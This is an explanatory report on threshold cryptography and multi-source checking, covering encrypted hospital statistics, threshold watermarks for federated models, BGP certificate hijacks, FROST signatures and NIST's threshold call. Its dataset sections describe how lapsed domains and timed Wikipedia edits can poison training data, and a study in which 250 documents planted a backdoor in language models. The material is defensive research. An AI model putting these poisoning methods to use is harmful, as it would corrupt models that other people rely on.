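Hospitals are fewer and more reliable than phones, so a study can more easily require all of them to take part. *Fully Homomorphic Encryption for Statistical Modeling* (Narasimhan, 2026) presented software for fitting medical models with encryption that allows calculation on encrypted numbers. As in the IACR's failed election, each site holds part of the private key, and all sites must help decrypt. In every round, the coordinator proposes values for the model, and each site calculates how well they fit its patients' data and encrypts the result. The coordinator adds the encrypted results, and the sites together decrypt only the total.

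Narasimhan tested this on data from 235 patients with lymphoma, a cancer of the immune system, divided among three sites. The test used a standard model of survival times. The model's five coefficients matched those from the same calculation without encryption to within 1.73 × 10⁻¹², so encryption made no practical difference to the result. A larger model started from 100 gene measurements and selected the same 39 as a fit on the pooled data. All three sites were simulated in one program on one computer, so the test did not cover network delays or real outages.

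If one site cannot be reached, the software stops the round. Narasimhan warns against filling the gap with an encrypted zero, because the program would add it as if it were the site's real answer and produce a wrong model without an error message. The larger model took 112 rounds to fit, so if each of the three sites missed one round in a hundred, about three rounds would have to be repeated.

A permanently lost key is less serious here than it was in the IACR election, because the hospitals still have their data and can start again with new keys. If a site leaves the study, the others can continue without its patients, but the result may change. In Narasimhan's test, each site had a different subtype of lymphoma, so losing a site would have removed a subtype from the study. Stopping the training when a site drops out therefore makes more sense here than in keyboard training, where losing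 one phone among thousands hardly changes the result.

The 3-of-3 rule also gives less privacy than it seems to, because two sites that know the decrypted total can subtract their own answers to get the third site's. Under a 2-of-3 rule, the same two sites could decrypt that answer directly. The main advantage of 3-of-3 is that the third site can refuse to help decrypt a suspicious request.

That advantage disappears if sites approve every request automatically. Narasimhan gave an example in which a hospital learned a laboratory's secret formula from five harmless-looking queries. The formula multiplied four test results by weights and added a constant. The hospital sent encrypted test results and received encrypted scores, which it could decrypt. It learned the constant by sending all zeros, then learned the weights from four more queries. The encryption worked correctly throughout. Splitting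 the key would have given more people a say in each decryption, but each approved answer would have revealed just as much.

### A watermark that no client can check alone

After training, every client may have a copy of the model, and any of them could leak or sell it. A watermark, a hidden pattern in the weights, can help the group show that a suspect model came from theirs. But if every client knows the pattern, any of them can remove it, and if each client adds its own pattern, averaging the clients' updates weakens all of the patterns.

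*Collaborative Threshold Watermarking* (Bakr, Ambreth and Lukas, ICML 2026) proposed a watermark that t of K clients must work together to check. In a group of five hospitals with t = 3, for example, no single hospital could claim the model or remove the watermark.

The watermark key is a list of random numbers, one for each weight in the model. A trusted dealer splits the key with Shamir's scheme and then deletes it, or the clients generate the shares together so that nobody ever has the key. In each training round, clients multiply their shares by Shamir's reconstruction coefficients, so that the results add up to the key. Each client scales down its result, adds it to its model update, and sends the sum through secure aggregation. The averaged update then moves the model slightly in the direction of the key, although no client or server has seen the key.

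If fewer than t clients take part in a round, they leave out the watermark. A client that drops out late is harder to handle, because the reconstruction weights depend on which clients take part. If it disappears after the others have calculated their weights, the remaining pieces no longer add up to the key, and the clients add random numbers to the model instead.

To check a suspect model, the group multiplies each of its weights by the matching number in the key and adds up the products. It can do this without reconstructing the key. Take a model with only two weights, a key of (3, 5) and a threshold of two. The dealer draws the random numbers 10 and 20, so client 1 gets the share (13, 25) and client 2 gets (23, 45). If the suspect model has the weights (2, 1), the clients calculate

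client 1: 13 · 2 + 25 · 1 = 51

client 2: 23 · 2 + 45 · 1 = 91

The reconstruction weights for these two clients are 2 and −1, so the result is 2 · 51 − 91 = 11. Computing directly with the key gives the same result, 3 · 2 + 5 · 1 = 11.

The group then converts the result into a z-score, which is the number of standard deviations by which the match exceeds the average for unmarked models. A score of 4 or more counts as a detection. An unmarked model would reach that by chance about once in 31,000 tests.

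### How well the mark lasts

Bakr and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a fairly small image classifier, on three standard image datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet) with between 4 and 128 clients. They reported z-scores instead of detection rates. The shared watermark's z-score stayed above 4 on all three datasets, even with 128 clients. When each client embedded its own pattern, the scores fell below 4 with 16 or more clients, although those patterns were four times as strong. The paper's text and table give different figures for the accuracy loss from the shared watermark, but both are below a third of a percentage point at the recommended strength.

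They then tried to remove the mark.

| Attack | Result |
|---|---|
| Deleting up to 90% of the weights or channels | Mark still detectable |
| Storing each weight in four bits | Mark still detectable |
| Further training on up to 20% of the original data | Mark still detectable, less accurate model |
| Further training against an estimate of the key | Mark removed only with a large loss of accuracy |
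| Training a new model to imitate the old one | Mark removed, but a good copy needs a lot of data |

Imitation is a serious weakness for small groups. The attacker could not produce a good copy with less than 20% of the training data, but if five hospitals contribute equal amounts, each already has 20%, and two together have 40%. Those two might be able to make an unmarked copy without a third hospital's share. In a group of 128, each client has less than 1% of the data, so the watermark offers much better protection.

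The tests also covered only clients that followed the rules during training and had similar data, but data often differs between hospitals. Checking the watermark requires the suspect model's weights, so the group can't test a stolen model that the thief offers only through a website.

### What the coalition knows afterwards

After one check without reconstruction, the coalition learns a single number about the key. In the small example, it learns that twice the first number plus the second is 11, which is true of many keys. ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, so one check reveals very little about the key. The clients should add their results through secure aggregation so that only the total is visible.

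Repeated checks are safe only if the coalition chooses the models carefully. A dishonest member could submit a fake suspect model with the weights (1, 0), and the check would return the first number in the key, the same trick that revealed the laboratory's formula. Reading the whole key would take about 11 million checks, so limiting the number of checks would prevent it. The members should also confirm that each suspect model is real.

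However, the result may not convince an outside judge, who can't tell from a z-score alone whether the clients used the original key or made up their numbers. A single lying client can also change the score, just as a false share changes a reconstructed secret. To prevent later changes to the key, the dealer can publish a commitment before training, a kind of sealed record that reveals nothing about the key but matches no other key. Opening the commitment proves which key the group used, but the coalition must first reconstruct the key.

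After the group opens the commitment, everyone who saw the key can check for the watermark on their own and try to subtract it from the model, so the threshold has in effect fallen from t to one. New shares would not help, because copies of the model already in circulation still carry the old watermark. The group has good reason to use the private check for routine suspicions and open the commitment only when a case is worth giving up the watermark.

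## Checking web certificates and training data against several sources

Web certificates and training data are often public, so the main danger is that someone accepts a false certificate or false data, not that a secret leaks. Checking several sources reduces this danger if an attacker can't mislead them all at once. That condition failed at Bybit because three signers relied on the same website.

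### How an attacker gets a certificate for someone else's website

A web certificate links a domain name to a public key. Browsers use it to confirm that they have reached the real site before sending a password or card number. Organisations called certificate authorities issue certificates after checking that the applicant controls the domain. Typically, the authority gives the applicant a random value to put on the website, then fetches the page to check for it. The connection is unencrypted because the site may not have a certificate yet.

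An attacker can interfere with the route to the website. Internet networks use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce which blocks of addresses they can reach, and BGP does not check whether these announcements are true. The attack has five steps.

1. The attacker's network announces the block of addresses that contains the victim's website.
2. Some other networks believe the announcement and send their traffic for that block to the attacker.
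3. The attacker asks an authority for a certificate for the victim's domain and receives a random value.
4. The authority tries to fetch the page. If its traffic takes the false route, it reaches the attacker's server, which returns the value.
5. The authority issues the certificate. The attacker can end the hijack within minutes and keep a certificate that browsers everywhere accept.

*Bamboozling Certificate Authorities with BGP* presented the first real-world demonstration. In another test, described in *Securing Internet Applications from Routing Attacks* (2020), researchers got certificates from five leading authorities, in as little as 35 seconds. Criminals first used the method in 2022, to steal millions of dollars' worth of cryptocurrency, according to Cimaszewski, Birge-Lee and colleagues in *How Effective is Multiple-Vantage-Point Domain Control Validation?*

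A false announcement for a block of the same size as the real one usually misleads only part of the internet, so an authority that checks from several distant places will probably reach the real website from some of them and find the random value missing. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit and the world's largest authority, began doing this in February 2020. It issued a certificate if the check from its own data centre succeeded and so did at least two of three remote checks, from Oregon, Ohio and Frankfurt.

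### The rules from March 2025 to December 2026

In August 2024 the CA/Browser Forum (2024), where certificate authorities and browser makers agree on common rules, voted to make such checks compulsory. The *Latest Baseline Requirements* call each place where a check is made a "network perspective". The authority's main perspective must approve the request, and enough remote perspectives must confirm the result.

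| From | Minimum remote perspectives | Confirmations needed at that minimum | Regions the confirmations must cover | If too few confirm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 March 2025 | 2 | 1 | No rule | Authority may still issue |
| 15 September 2025 | 2 | 1 | No rule | Authority must refuse |
| 15 March 2026 | 3 | 2 | At least 2 | Authority must refuse |
| 15 June 2026 | 4 | 3 | At least 2 | Authority must refuse |
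| 15 December 2026 | 5 | 4 | At least 2 | Authority must refuse |

Each region is the area served by one of the five registries that hand out internet addresses. Since March 2026 an authority must refuse a certificate if all the confirmations come from one region. Perspectives must also be at least 500 km apart and may not share stored answers from earlier lookups.

With two to five remote perspectives, the rule allows one to fail to confirm, and with six or more, it allows two. A missing answer counts against the request just as a contradictory one does, so the rule is fail-secure. An authority may retry immediately and without limit, but it can't count confirmations from earlier attempts. An attacker therefore has to mislead enough perspectives at the same time, unlike a thief of key shares, who can collect them over several years.

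Adding a sixth perspective can make an attack easier, because an authority needs only four confirmations whether it uses five perspectives or six. Suppose a hijack has a 30% chance of misleading each perspective, independently of the others. The hijack then gets four confirmations 3.1% of the time with five perspectives and 7.0% of the time with six. But the sixth perspective also reduces wrongful refusals. If each perspective has a 2% chance of failing to confirm an honest request, they fall from 0.38% to 0.015%. An authority that wants more protection against hijacks can use six perspectives and require five confirmations.

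### One false answer and one missing answer

The system rejects false claims if q > f and accepts true ones if n − u − f ≥ q. These are the conditions for key shares, with the quorum q in place of k. For example, a system might have four sources and a quorum of two, with one source giving false answers and another silent. If a claim is false, only the source giving false answers confirms it, so the claim falls short of the quorum and the system rejects it. If a claim is true, that source denies it but the two honest sources confirm it, so the system accepts it.

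The check cannot tolerate a second failure. If another source also gives false answers, the two can get a false claim accepted. If an honest source goes silent instead, true claims fail the check, which is inconvenient, but no false claim is accepted.

Since June 2026, the rule for certificates has required confirmations from three of four remote perspectives. An attacker who misleads two perspectives still can't get a false certificate, but an honest applicant is refused if one perspective is misled and another doesn't respond. The Forum has therefore put more weight on stopping false certificates than on avoiding refusals. That seems right, because an honest applicant can try again, while the holder of a false certificate can steal passwords until someone notices.

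### How many hijacks the checks stop

Cimaszewski and colleagues simulated hijacks from 1,000 randomly chosen networks against about a million of Let's Encrypt's customer domains. They included attacks on the servers that translate domain names into addresses, because hijacking one of these can also send the certificate authority to the wrong website. The table shows the share of networks from which an attacker could not get a false certificate for a typical domain.

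| Arrangement | Attacking networks that fail |
|---|---|
| One location | 76% |
| Three remote perspectives, two must confirm | 88.6% |
| The same three, all must confirm | 96.5% |
| Five at more than one cloud provider, four must confirm | 97.5% |
| Five at more than one cloud provider, all must confirm | 99.3% |

Let's Encrypt's three remote perspectives all ran in Amazon's cloud, and two of them were in the United States. If a hijack affected both of those, Frankfurt could detect it but could not block the request alone. Adding Stockholm would have raised the figure from 88.6% to 93.2%, because Frankfurt and Stockholm together could block a request. The Forum's regional rule would also have stopped such a hijack, since all the confirmations would have come from North America. But under that rule, an outage in Frankfurt, the only perspective outside North America, would have stopped all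 certificates from being issued. Having two perspectives in each region avoids that problem.

The rules define separation by distance and region, not by who runs the network. On average, two Amazon data centres shared 34% of their directly connected networks and two Microsoft data centres shared 78%, while an Amazon and a Microsoft data centre shared 15%. Perspectives at one provider are therefore more likely to follow the same false route, even when they are on different continents. Let's Encrypt had chosen a single provider because using several would have required separate contracts, tools and maintenance.

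Simulated routes often differ from real ones. In *A Framework to Evaluate MPIC Security using Real-World BGP Announcements*, Birge-Lee, Brown and colleagues (2025) hijacked their own addresses almost 1,500 times and recorded where traffic from 106 possible perspectives went. The best combinations of perspectives stopped just over 87% of the hijacks. All the attacking and victim servers were in one hosting company's data centres, so the figure could differ for other networks.

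### Honest applicants who get refused

In *Experiences Deploying Multi-Vantage-Point Domain Validation at Let's Encrypt*, Birge-Lee, Wang and colleagues examined 20 days of Let's Encrypt's records from September 2020. On a typical day, the remote checks caused Let's Encrypt to refuse about 1% of certificates that its own check would have allowed. Many applicants succeeded when they tried again, but over the 20 days the remote checks still left 0.65% of 36.8 million certificates, or about 240,000, unissued.

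More than half of the disagreements came from the system that translates domain names into addresses. When an owner changes a record, the servers that hold it do not all update at once, so two perspectives can get different answers even when there is no attack. Other websites blocked the remote checks because their firewalls accepted requests only from Let's Encrypt's main data centre, or because several requests arriving together looked like an attack.

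Allowing one remote perspective to disagree halved the number of refusals. Requiring all three to confirm would therefore have raised refusals from about 1% to about 2% a day, but it would also have cut the share of networks able to attack from 11.4% to 3.5%. Applicants could avoid some refusals by waiting until their address records had updated everywhere.

### A hijack that reached almost everyone

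Checking from several places does not help if the false route spreads across most of the internet. An attacker can spread it that widely by announcing a smaller block of addresses inside the victim's block, because routers always follow the more specific announcement.

An attacker used a route hijack to obtain a web certificate on 28 August 2026, according to Ipregistry's *A 33-Hour BGP Hijack Passed RPKI, Fooled Let's Encrypt, and Shipped Malware*, an article from a company that sells data about internet addresses. The German hosting company Hetzner announced a block of 65,536 addresses, and a Romanian network falsely announced 256 of them, including the update server for Virtualizor, a program that manages virtual machines. At its height, the hijack diverted about 72% of the networks in one monitoring system. Within 33 minutes the attacker had a Let's Encrypt certificate covering 26 domains,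 even though Let's Encrypt checked from five perspectives. The attacker then sent malware to servers that requested a Virtualizor update.

Signed routing records also failed to stop the attack. Network owners can publish these records to show who may announce their addresses, and many networks reject announcements that don't match. Hetzner's record allowed the company to announce smaller blocks, so the attacker passed the check by putting Hetzner's network number at the origin of the false route. Hetzner stopped the hijack after twelve hours by announcing the same small block itself, but it withdrew that announcement too early, and the attacker returned. Hetzner has since narrowed its record.

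A digital signature on the update would have given customers a separate source for verifying it. Virtualizor's update program did not check for a signature, so it accepted whatever came from a server with a valid certificate. If the program had already contained the company's public key and checked signatures against it, the attacker would have needed the private signing key as well as the false route.

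### Training images at lapsed addresses

Many image datasets are lists of web addresses and captions. Publishing the images themselves would take hundreds of terabytes and could infringe copyright or privacy, so each user downloads them from the original websites. The image at an address can change after the list is published.

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) described how outsiders could exploit this. Domain names are rented, and when an owner stops paying, anyone can take over the name and put different images at the old addresses. At 2023 prices, $60 a year bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. The COYO-700M dataset was vulnerable when it was released, because collecting it had taken almost a year and some of the domains had already lapsed.

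To measure the effect safely, Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, all from domains that would have cost at most $1,000 in total to buy. They kept the original captions because someone who buys a domain cannot change them. The changes affected 0.00025% of the dataset, but a model trained on it mislabelled a chosen picture in 60% of attempts. In a second test, a safety filter wrongly marked a chosen picture as unsafe more than 90% of the time.

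They also bought expired domains that appeared in ten datasets and counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They searched two datasets for signs that anyone had already poisoned them this way and found none.

### What a hash rejects

Carlini and colleagues recommended publishing a cryptographic hash of each image with the list. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and in practice nobody can make a different file with the same hash. The user computes the hash of each downloaded image and discards the image if its hash does not match the published one.

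Checking hashes blocks the lapsed-domain attack but also rejects harmless changes. In a dataset of 3.3 million images collected by 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million of those matched their original hashes. The other 1.8 million (62%) had changed, often because a website had resized an image or saved it in another format. A user who checked the hashes would have lost most of the remaining dataset, even though there was no evidence of an attack.

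A perceptual hash stays nearly the same when an image is resized, so using one would avoid discarding many of these images. But an attacker can alter a poisoned image until its perceptual hash matches the original's, so this looser check gives little protection.

Publishing hashes also doesn't help if nobody checks them. Two older face datasets had hashes, but only one of the six most popular download programs for each dataset verified them. After Carlini and colleagues warned the publishers, six datasets added hashes. The researchers also added an optional check to the most widely used download program. Three large datasets published later in 2023 had no hashes.

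### Why a tiny fraction is enough

Training on a larger dataset does not necessarily protect a model from poisoned data. In October 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in language models of four sizes, making them produce gibberish whenever a prompt contained a certain phrase. The largest model had 13 billion parameters and trained on more than 20 times as much data as the smallest, but it needed no more poisoned documents. The experiment did not establish whether the same number would produce more dangerous behaviour or work on much larger models.

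Spot checks are unlikely to find so few documents. If a developer inspects one document in every thousand at random, the sample has a 78% chance of containing none of the 250.

An attacker could insert documents into training data without owning a website by editing Wikipedia. Training datasets use periodic snapshots of Wikipedia, and Carlini and colleagues found that they could predict roughly when the snapshot program would copy each article. An attacker could make an edit just before that moment, and the snapshot would keep it even if a volunteer removed it minutes later. They estimated that 6.5% of such edits to the English edition would end up in the snapshot. At that rate, getting 250 altered articles into a snapshot would take about 3,850 edits, and Wikipedia would probably block the accounts long before then. An attacker with a narrower aim, or one who chose an edition with fewer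 volunteers, would have a better chance.

### Three ways to check a download

Users who check data against one publisher's hashes all rely on the same source, however many users there are. An intruder who changes the publisher's list can therefore mislead them all.

Several parties could instead download each image when the list is compiled and sign the hash they obtain. Users would accept a hash only if q parties had signed it, so a dishonest publisher could no longer change a hash alone. The parties need separate computers and network routes, for the same reasons as certificate perspectives. Because they all download from the same website, they can confirm what its owner served them but not whether the image is safe.

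In a third method, one user downloads each image several times, days or weeks apart, and keeps it only if it stays the same. This works well against brief changes, such as a hijack or an edit that volunteers soon remove. It does not help if a new owner took control of the domain before the first download, because that owner can serve the same poisoned image every time.

| Event | One publisher's hashes | Hashes signed by q parties | Repeated downloads |
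|---|---|---|---|
| Domain changes hands after the list comes out | Detected | Detected | Missed if every download is after the sale |
| Intruder changes the publisher's hashes | Missed | Detected if fewer than q parties sign the change | No hashes to change |
| One-day hijack while the publisher collects images | Missed | Detected if it misleads fewer than q parties | Detected if some downloads are on other days |
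| Original owner posts a poisoned image from the start | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Owner resizes a harmless image after the first download | Image lost | Image lost | Image lost |

A signed hash needs a larger quorum than a yes-or-no claim, because honest parties may see different versions. Suppose four parties download an image and the website resizes it halfway through. Two sign the old hash and two sign the new one, so both versions pass under a quorum of two. The rule 2q > n + f, which prevented conflicting client lists in federated training, also prevents this. If one party may be dishonest and another silent, the group needs six parties and a quorum of four.

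Combining the second and third methods gives better protection than either alone. If six parties download on different days and over different networks, a brief hijack can mislead only some of them. A dataset publisher can usually spread its checks over weeks, but a certificate authority cannot, because applicants expect an answer within seconds. Discarding a doubtful image also does less harm than refusing a website its certificate, unless the publisher has to discard most of the dataset.

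None of this stops a website owner who posts poisoned images from the beginning. For that case, Carlini and colleagues suggested accepting an image and its caption only if they appear on many different websites. The websites would then be the sources, and an attacker would have to control several. This rule would remove most rare material and would count copies as independent confirmation even if every site took the image from the same place.

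## Signing without rebuilding the key in NIST's threshold call

Plain secret sharing is a poor fit for a signing key because the owner must rebuild the key for every signature, and each rebuild gives an intruder another chance to copy it. In a threshold signature, each of k holders instead uses its share to compute part of a signature, and the parts combine into an ordinary signature that anyone can check with one public key.

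AI companies could use threshold signatures for model files and software updates. Someone who replaces a model file with a backdoored version can reach every customer who downloads it. If customers' software accepts only signed files, and signing requires three of the five employees who hold shares of the key, no single employee can release a tampered file.

### Making a key that nobody holds

This example, like the election one, uses powers of 2 modulo 23, which repeat every eleven steps, so exponents are counted modulo 11. Suppose three holders want a 2-of-3 key. Each picks a random straight line and gives every holder, including itself, the line's height at that holder's number. Each also publishes 2 raised to each of its line's two coefficients.

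| Drawn by | Line | Piece for holder 1 | Piece for holder 2 | Piece for holder 3 | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holder 1 | 3 + 2t | 5 | 7 | 9 | 8, 4 |
| Holder 2 | 4 + 4t | 8 | 1 | 5 | 16, 16 |
| Holder 3 | 2 + t | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4, 2 |
| Combined | 9 + 7t | 5 | 1 | 8 | 6, 13 |

Like ElectionGuard's trustees, the holders each add up the pieces they receive. The resulting shares, 5, 1 and 8, lie on the line 9 + 7t, so the private key is 9. Anyone can multiply the first published numbers, 8, 16 and 4, to get the public key, 6.

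The published numbers also let holders check their pieces. Holder 3 received 9 from holder 1 and computes 2⁹ = 6. The published numbers give 8 · 4³ = 512, which is also 6, so the piece is correct. If holder 1 had sent 10, holder 3 would have found 2¹⁰ = 12 and complained before anyone used the key. For a polynomial with coefficients a₀, a₁, a₂ and so on, the owner publishes A₀ = g^a₀, A₁ = g^a₁, A₂ = g^a₂ and so on. Holder j accepts the piece s if

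g^s = A₀ · A₁^j · A₂^(j²) · …

Paul Feldman proposed this form of verifiable secret sharing in 1987. It detects when an owner hands out inconsistent shares, but anyone who can solve the discrete logarithm problem, which means working back from a power to its exponent, can recover the secret 3 from the published 8.

Torben Pedersen removed that weakness in 1991 by adding a second base, h, and a second random number for each coefficient. With h = 3, the owner can commit to the secret 3 and the random number 2 by publishing 2³ · 3² = 72, which is 3 modulo 23. The secret 5 with the random number 10 gives the same result, and every other possible secret also has one random number that fits. The commitment therefore reveals nothing about the secret, even to someone with unlimited computing power. But an owner who can compute discrete logarithms could later claim to have committed to 5. Pedersen's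 method therefore relies on the difficulty of that problem to prevent the owner from changing the secret, whereas Feldman's relies on it to keep the secret hidden.

### Adding up partial signatures

In a Schnorr signature, a signer with private key x and public key X = g^x draws a random number r and computes

R = g^r

c = hash(R, X, message)

z = r + c · x.

The signature is the pair (R, z). A verifier recomputes c and checks that g^z = R · X^c. The random r hides the private key, much as a mask hides a model update in federated training.

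FROST, which Chelsea Komlo and Ian Goldberg published in 2020, splits this calculation among k holders in two rounds.

1. Each signer draws two random numbers, d and e, and publishes g^d and g^e.
2. Each signer hashes its own number, the message and everyone's published values to get a number ρ. It then computes its mask, d + ρe. The product of g^(d + ρe) over all signers is R, which anyone can compute from the published values. The signers hash R, the public key and the message to get c, and each returns d + ρe + cλs, where s is its share and λ is its weight in Shamir's reconstruction.

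These partial signatures add up to z. The masks add up to r, and the weighted shares add up to x, so the result is an ordinary Schnorr signature.

Suppose holders 1 and 2 sign while holder 3 is away, and the hash gives c = 3.

| | Holder 1 | Holder 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share s | 5 | 1 |
| Weight λ | 2 | −1 |
| Random numbers d and e | 4 and 3 | 2 and 5 |
| ρ | 2 | 3 |
| Mask d + ρe | 10 | 17 = 6 |
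| Partial signature | 10 + 3 · 2 · 5 = 40 = 7 | 6 − 3 · 1 = 3 |

The masks add up to 16, which is 5 modulo 11, so R is 2⁵ = 9. The signature is R = 9 and z = 7 + 3 = 10. A verifier computes 2¹⁰ = 12 and 9 · 6³ = 12, and accepts the signature because the two results match.

Anyone can check each partial signature in the same way against the published values, so the group can tell who sent a false one. If a signer sends a false partial signature or none, the others have to start again with a different signer, because R and the weights depend on who takes part. In a 2-of-3 scheme, holder 3 can take that signer's place.

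Signers must never reuse d and e. An attacker who has three signatures made with the same d and e has three equations in three unknowns (d, e and the signer's share) and can usually solve for all three. A machine restored from an old backup could make this mistake if the backup contained random numbers the machine had already used.

The number ρ ties each partial signature to one message and one set of signers. Earlier two-round designs used only one random number per signer, which let an attacker open many signing sessions at once and combine the honest signers' answers into a signature on a message nobody had approved. Benhamouda, Lepoint and colleagues showed in 2020 that about 256 simultaneous sessions are enough to attack the usual 256-bit keys efficiently.

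### Why k − 1 holders cannot forge

Holder 2's share, 1, fits every private key from 0 to 10. The public key, 6, fits only the private key 9, but finding 9 from 6 requires computing a discrete logarithm. This is easy with the small numbers here but believed to be infeasible with suitable large ones.

Past signatures do not help a forger either, because someone who knows only the public key can make up values that look just like them. The forger can choose c and z at random and calculate the R that fits them. The only difference from a real signature is that c is not the hash of R and the message.

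To complete the argument, suppose a forger could sign anyway. A mathematician could run the forger twice with the same R but a different hash function, and get two answers, z and z′, for the challenges c and c′. Then

x = (z − z′) / (c − c′).

With R = 9, the challenge 3 gives z = 10 and the challenge 5 gives z′ = 6. The formula gives 4/(−2) = −2, which equals the private key, 9, modulo 11. A successful forger could therefore be used to compute discrete logarithms. The full proof for FROST must also cover dishonest signers in simultaneous sessions, and it needs a somewhat stronger assumption than the hardness of one discrete logarithm.

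### Flaws in threshold-signing software

Feldman's check does not detect a holder who raises the threshold. Suppose holder 3 draws the parabola 2 + t + 3t² instead of a line and publishes three numbers instead of two. Every piece passes the check because it lies on the published curve. The shares become 8, 2 and 2, and holders 1 and 2 now reconstruct 2 · 8 − 2 = 14, which is 3 mod 11, instead of 9. Signing now requires all three holders. If holder 3 had also added a t³ term, even all three could not sign.

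The security firm Trail of Bits disclosed this flaw in several threshold-signing programs in 2024. The attacker gains no signing power but can lock everyone out of whatever the key controls. The fix is to reject any holder who publishes more than k numbers.

Other flaws exposed the key itself. In 2023, the digital-currency company Fireblocks disclosed two in wallet software that used threshold versions of ECDSA, a widely used signature standard. In one, a compromised holder could send the others a malformed encryption key, which their software failed to check, and later extract the complete signing key. The other affected a two-party scheme in which the signers were supposed to stop permanently after a failed signature. Some programmers let them continue, presumably to keep the wallet available when a network fault caused the failure. Without this fail-secure rule, an attacker who controlled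 only one of the two machines could learn roughly one bit of the key from each deliberate failure, and the whole key after a few hundred attempts.

### Who can release a model

In April 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of a tool for signing models. The tool hashes every file in a model and signs the list of hashes, so changing any file invalidates the signature. By default it uses Sigstore, a public service that gives a person or an automated build system a certificate lasting a few minutes and records the signature in a public log.

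Sigstore protects its root keys with a 3-of-5 rule. Five people each have a complete key, and software accepts a change to the root only with at least three of their signatures. This rule protects the service, but it doesn't protect a company whose own threshold is one because it lets a single employee or build system request a certificate and sign a release.

A company could require several separate signatures, as the Ronin bridge did, or use a threshold signature. Separate signatures show who approved a release, but every customer's software has to know the approvers' keys and count the signatures. With a threshold signature, customers need only one public key, and the company can replace a holder without telling them. But the signature does not show which holders signed, so the company needs a log to find out who approved a bad release.

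Neither design helps if the signers approve whatever one server shows them, as Bybit's did. For a software update, each signer can build the program from source on a separate machine and compare hashes, if the build always gives the same result. Repeating a large training run for each signer would cost far too much, so signers can compare the release file's hash with one that separate systems recorded when training and safety tests ended. This would catch a file swapped afterwards, but not a backdoor from poisoned training data.

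### What NIST asked for

NIST has not yet standardised threshold signatures. In January 2026 it published Brandão and Peralta's *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes*, a request to research teams for designs that never combine the key in one place. Each submission must contain a technical specification, open-source code, a report on experiments and notes on patents. The experiments should compare a run in which all parties are honest with a run in which at least one party is dishonest.

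Signatures made with threshold versions of NIST's own signature schemes must pass the ordinary verification procedure. A company could therefore split its signing key without changing any customer's software.

The call sets different standards of evidence for different attackers.

| Attacker | What a team must provide |
|---|---|
| Controls some holders and makes them break the protocol | A proof that the key stays secret and nobody can forge signatures |
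| Chooses which holders to compromise while the protocol runs | A technical argument, preferably a proof |
| Compromises more holders over time | A discussion of how to renew shares or replace holders |

The second attacker matters when only a few holders are chosen to sign. Suppose a system with 100 holders picks five at random for each signature, and any three of those five can sign. An attacker who compromised ten holders in advance has a 0.7% chance of controlling at least three of the five. An attacker who can wait for the choice and then compromise three of them succeeds every time.

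Share renewal protects against the third attacker. The holders jointly draw a line through zero, such as 2t, and each adds the line's height at their position to their share. In the example, 5, 1 and 8 become 7, 5 and 3, while the private key stays 9. A thief who combines holder 1's old share with holder 2's new one gets 2 · 5 − 5 = 5 instead of 9. Brandao's *Security of threshold schemes in the Threshold Call* (2025), which explains the draft call, only encouraged teams to discuss such mechanisms. The final call requires teams to discuss these mechanisms, but they still don't have to build them.

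NIST allows designs in which a dishonest key-share holder can stop a signature, as long as the key stays secret. This is a reasonable minimum for a research call, but a company that needs to release an urgent security fix would also want a way to identify and exclude that holder. NIST is particularly interested in designs that provide one.

Some protocols also have a small chance of failing no matter how little computing power the attacker has. NIST requires this chance to be about 2⁻⁴⁰ (one in a trillion) or less per run. Over a million signatures, the chance of at least one failure is then about one in a million or less.

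### Sixty previews

Teams had to submit a short preview and give a talk before submitting a full package. NIST numbered 60 previews over three rounds, with 26 in the first, 10 in the second and 24 in the third. Forty propose ways to sign, and 24 of those, including FROST, are in the category for NIST's own signature standards. Thirteen previews declare patents or pending patents that may apply.

The last talks took place on 13 October 2026. NIST had said it would confirm the package deadlines only after this round, and by 20 November it had not done so. The entries are therefore still proposals, and a company that adopts one now would do so before NIST's planned public analysis of the full packages.

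Three previews cover ML-DSA, NIST's main post-quantum signature scheme, which should withstand quantum computers. Mithril and Quorus came in the first round and TALUS in the second. All three include signing and key generation, and Mithril and TALUS declare patents. Their signatures must pass standard ML-DSA verification, so they are all the same size at a given security level. At the lowest level, a signature takes 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for Ed25519, a common Schnorr-type signature. The designs can differ in how many signers they support, how many rounds of messages the signers exchange and how much data they send.

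ML-DSA signing is harder to split among several parties than Schnorr signing. As in Schnorr, the signer computes a mask plus a challenge times a secret, but must discard the result if any number in it is too large, because publishing it could reveal something about the secret. At the lowest security level, signing takes 4.25 attempts on average. If three signers each had to pass a separate test with the same odds, they would need about 77.

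Shamir's shares and weights are usually large numbers, which makes matters worse. One solution is to divide the secret into small pieces, one for each group of k − 1 holders, and give each piece only to holders outside that group. The number of pieces grows as fast as the number of locks on Shamir's cabinet. Another solution is to keep the candidate signature in shares until the holders have jointly tested its size, which works better for large groups but requires more communication.

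### A hundred custodians for a key used once a year

Some signing keys, such as the key to an exchange's reserves or the root key for a company's software, are valuable but rarely needed. *How to Back Up High-Value Secret Keys* (Garg, Glaeser et al., 2026) describes a backup system for such keys with 100 custodians, any 67 of whom can recover the key. The key stays secret if up to 66 custodians are compromised and can still be recovered if 33 are missing.

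Each custodian has an online part and an offline part. Creating a backup uses only the online parts, so custodians don't have to open a safe for every new customer. Recovery needs the offline parts too. The system regularly assures owners that their backups still exist. Otherwise, an owner who signs once a year might discover a loss too late. The custodians can also renew their shares.

To recover a key, the custodians produce a signature with it. That signature looks like any other, so thieves can't tell from it that the owner has a high-value key. In Garg and colleagues' tests, creating a backup took 10 seconds and recovery took less than 2 milliseconds, but getting 67 custodians to fetch their offline parts would take far longer.

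The system uses BLS signatures, which rely on pairing-friendly elliptic curves. In December 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) listed pairing-based cryptography among the methods that operators of classified systems should look for and replace.

### Weaknesses found in December 2026

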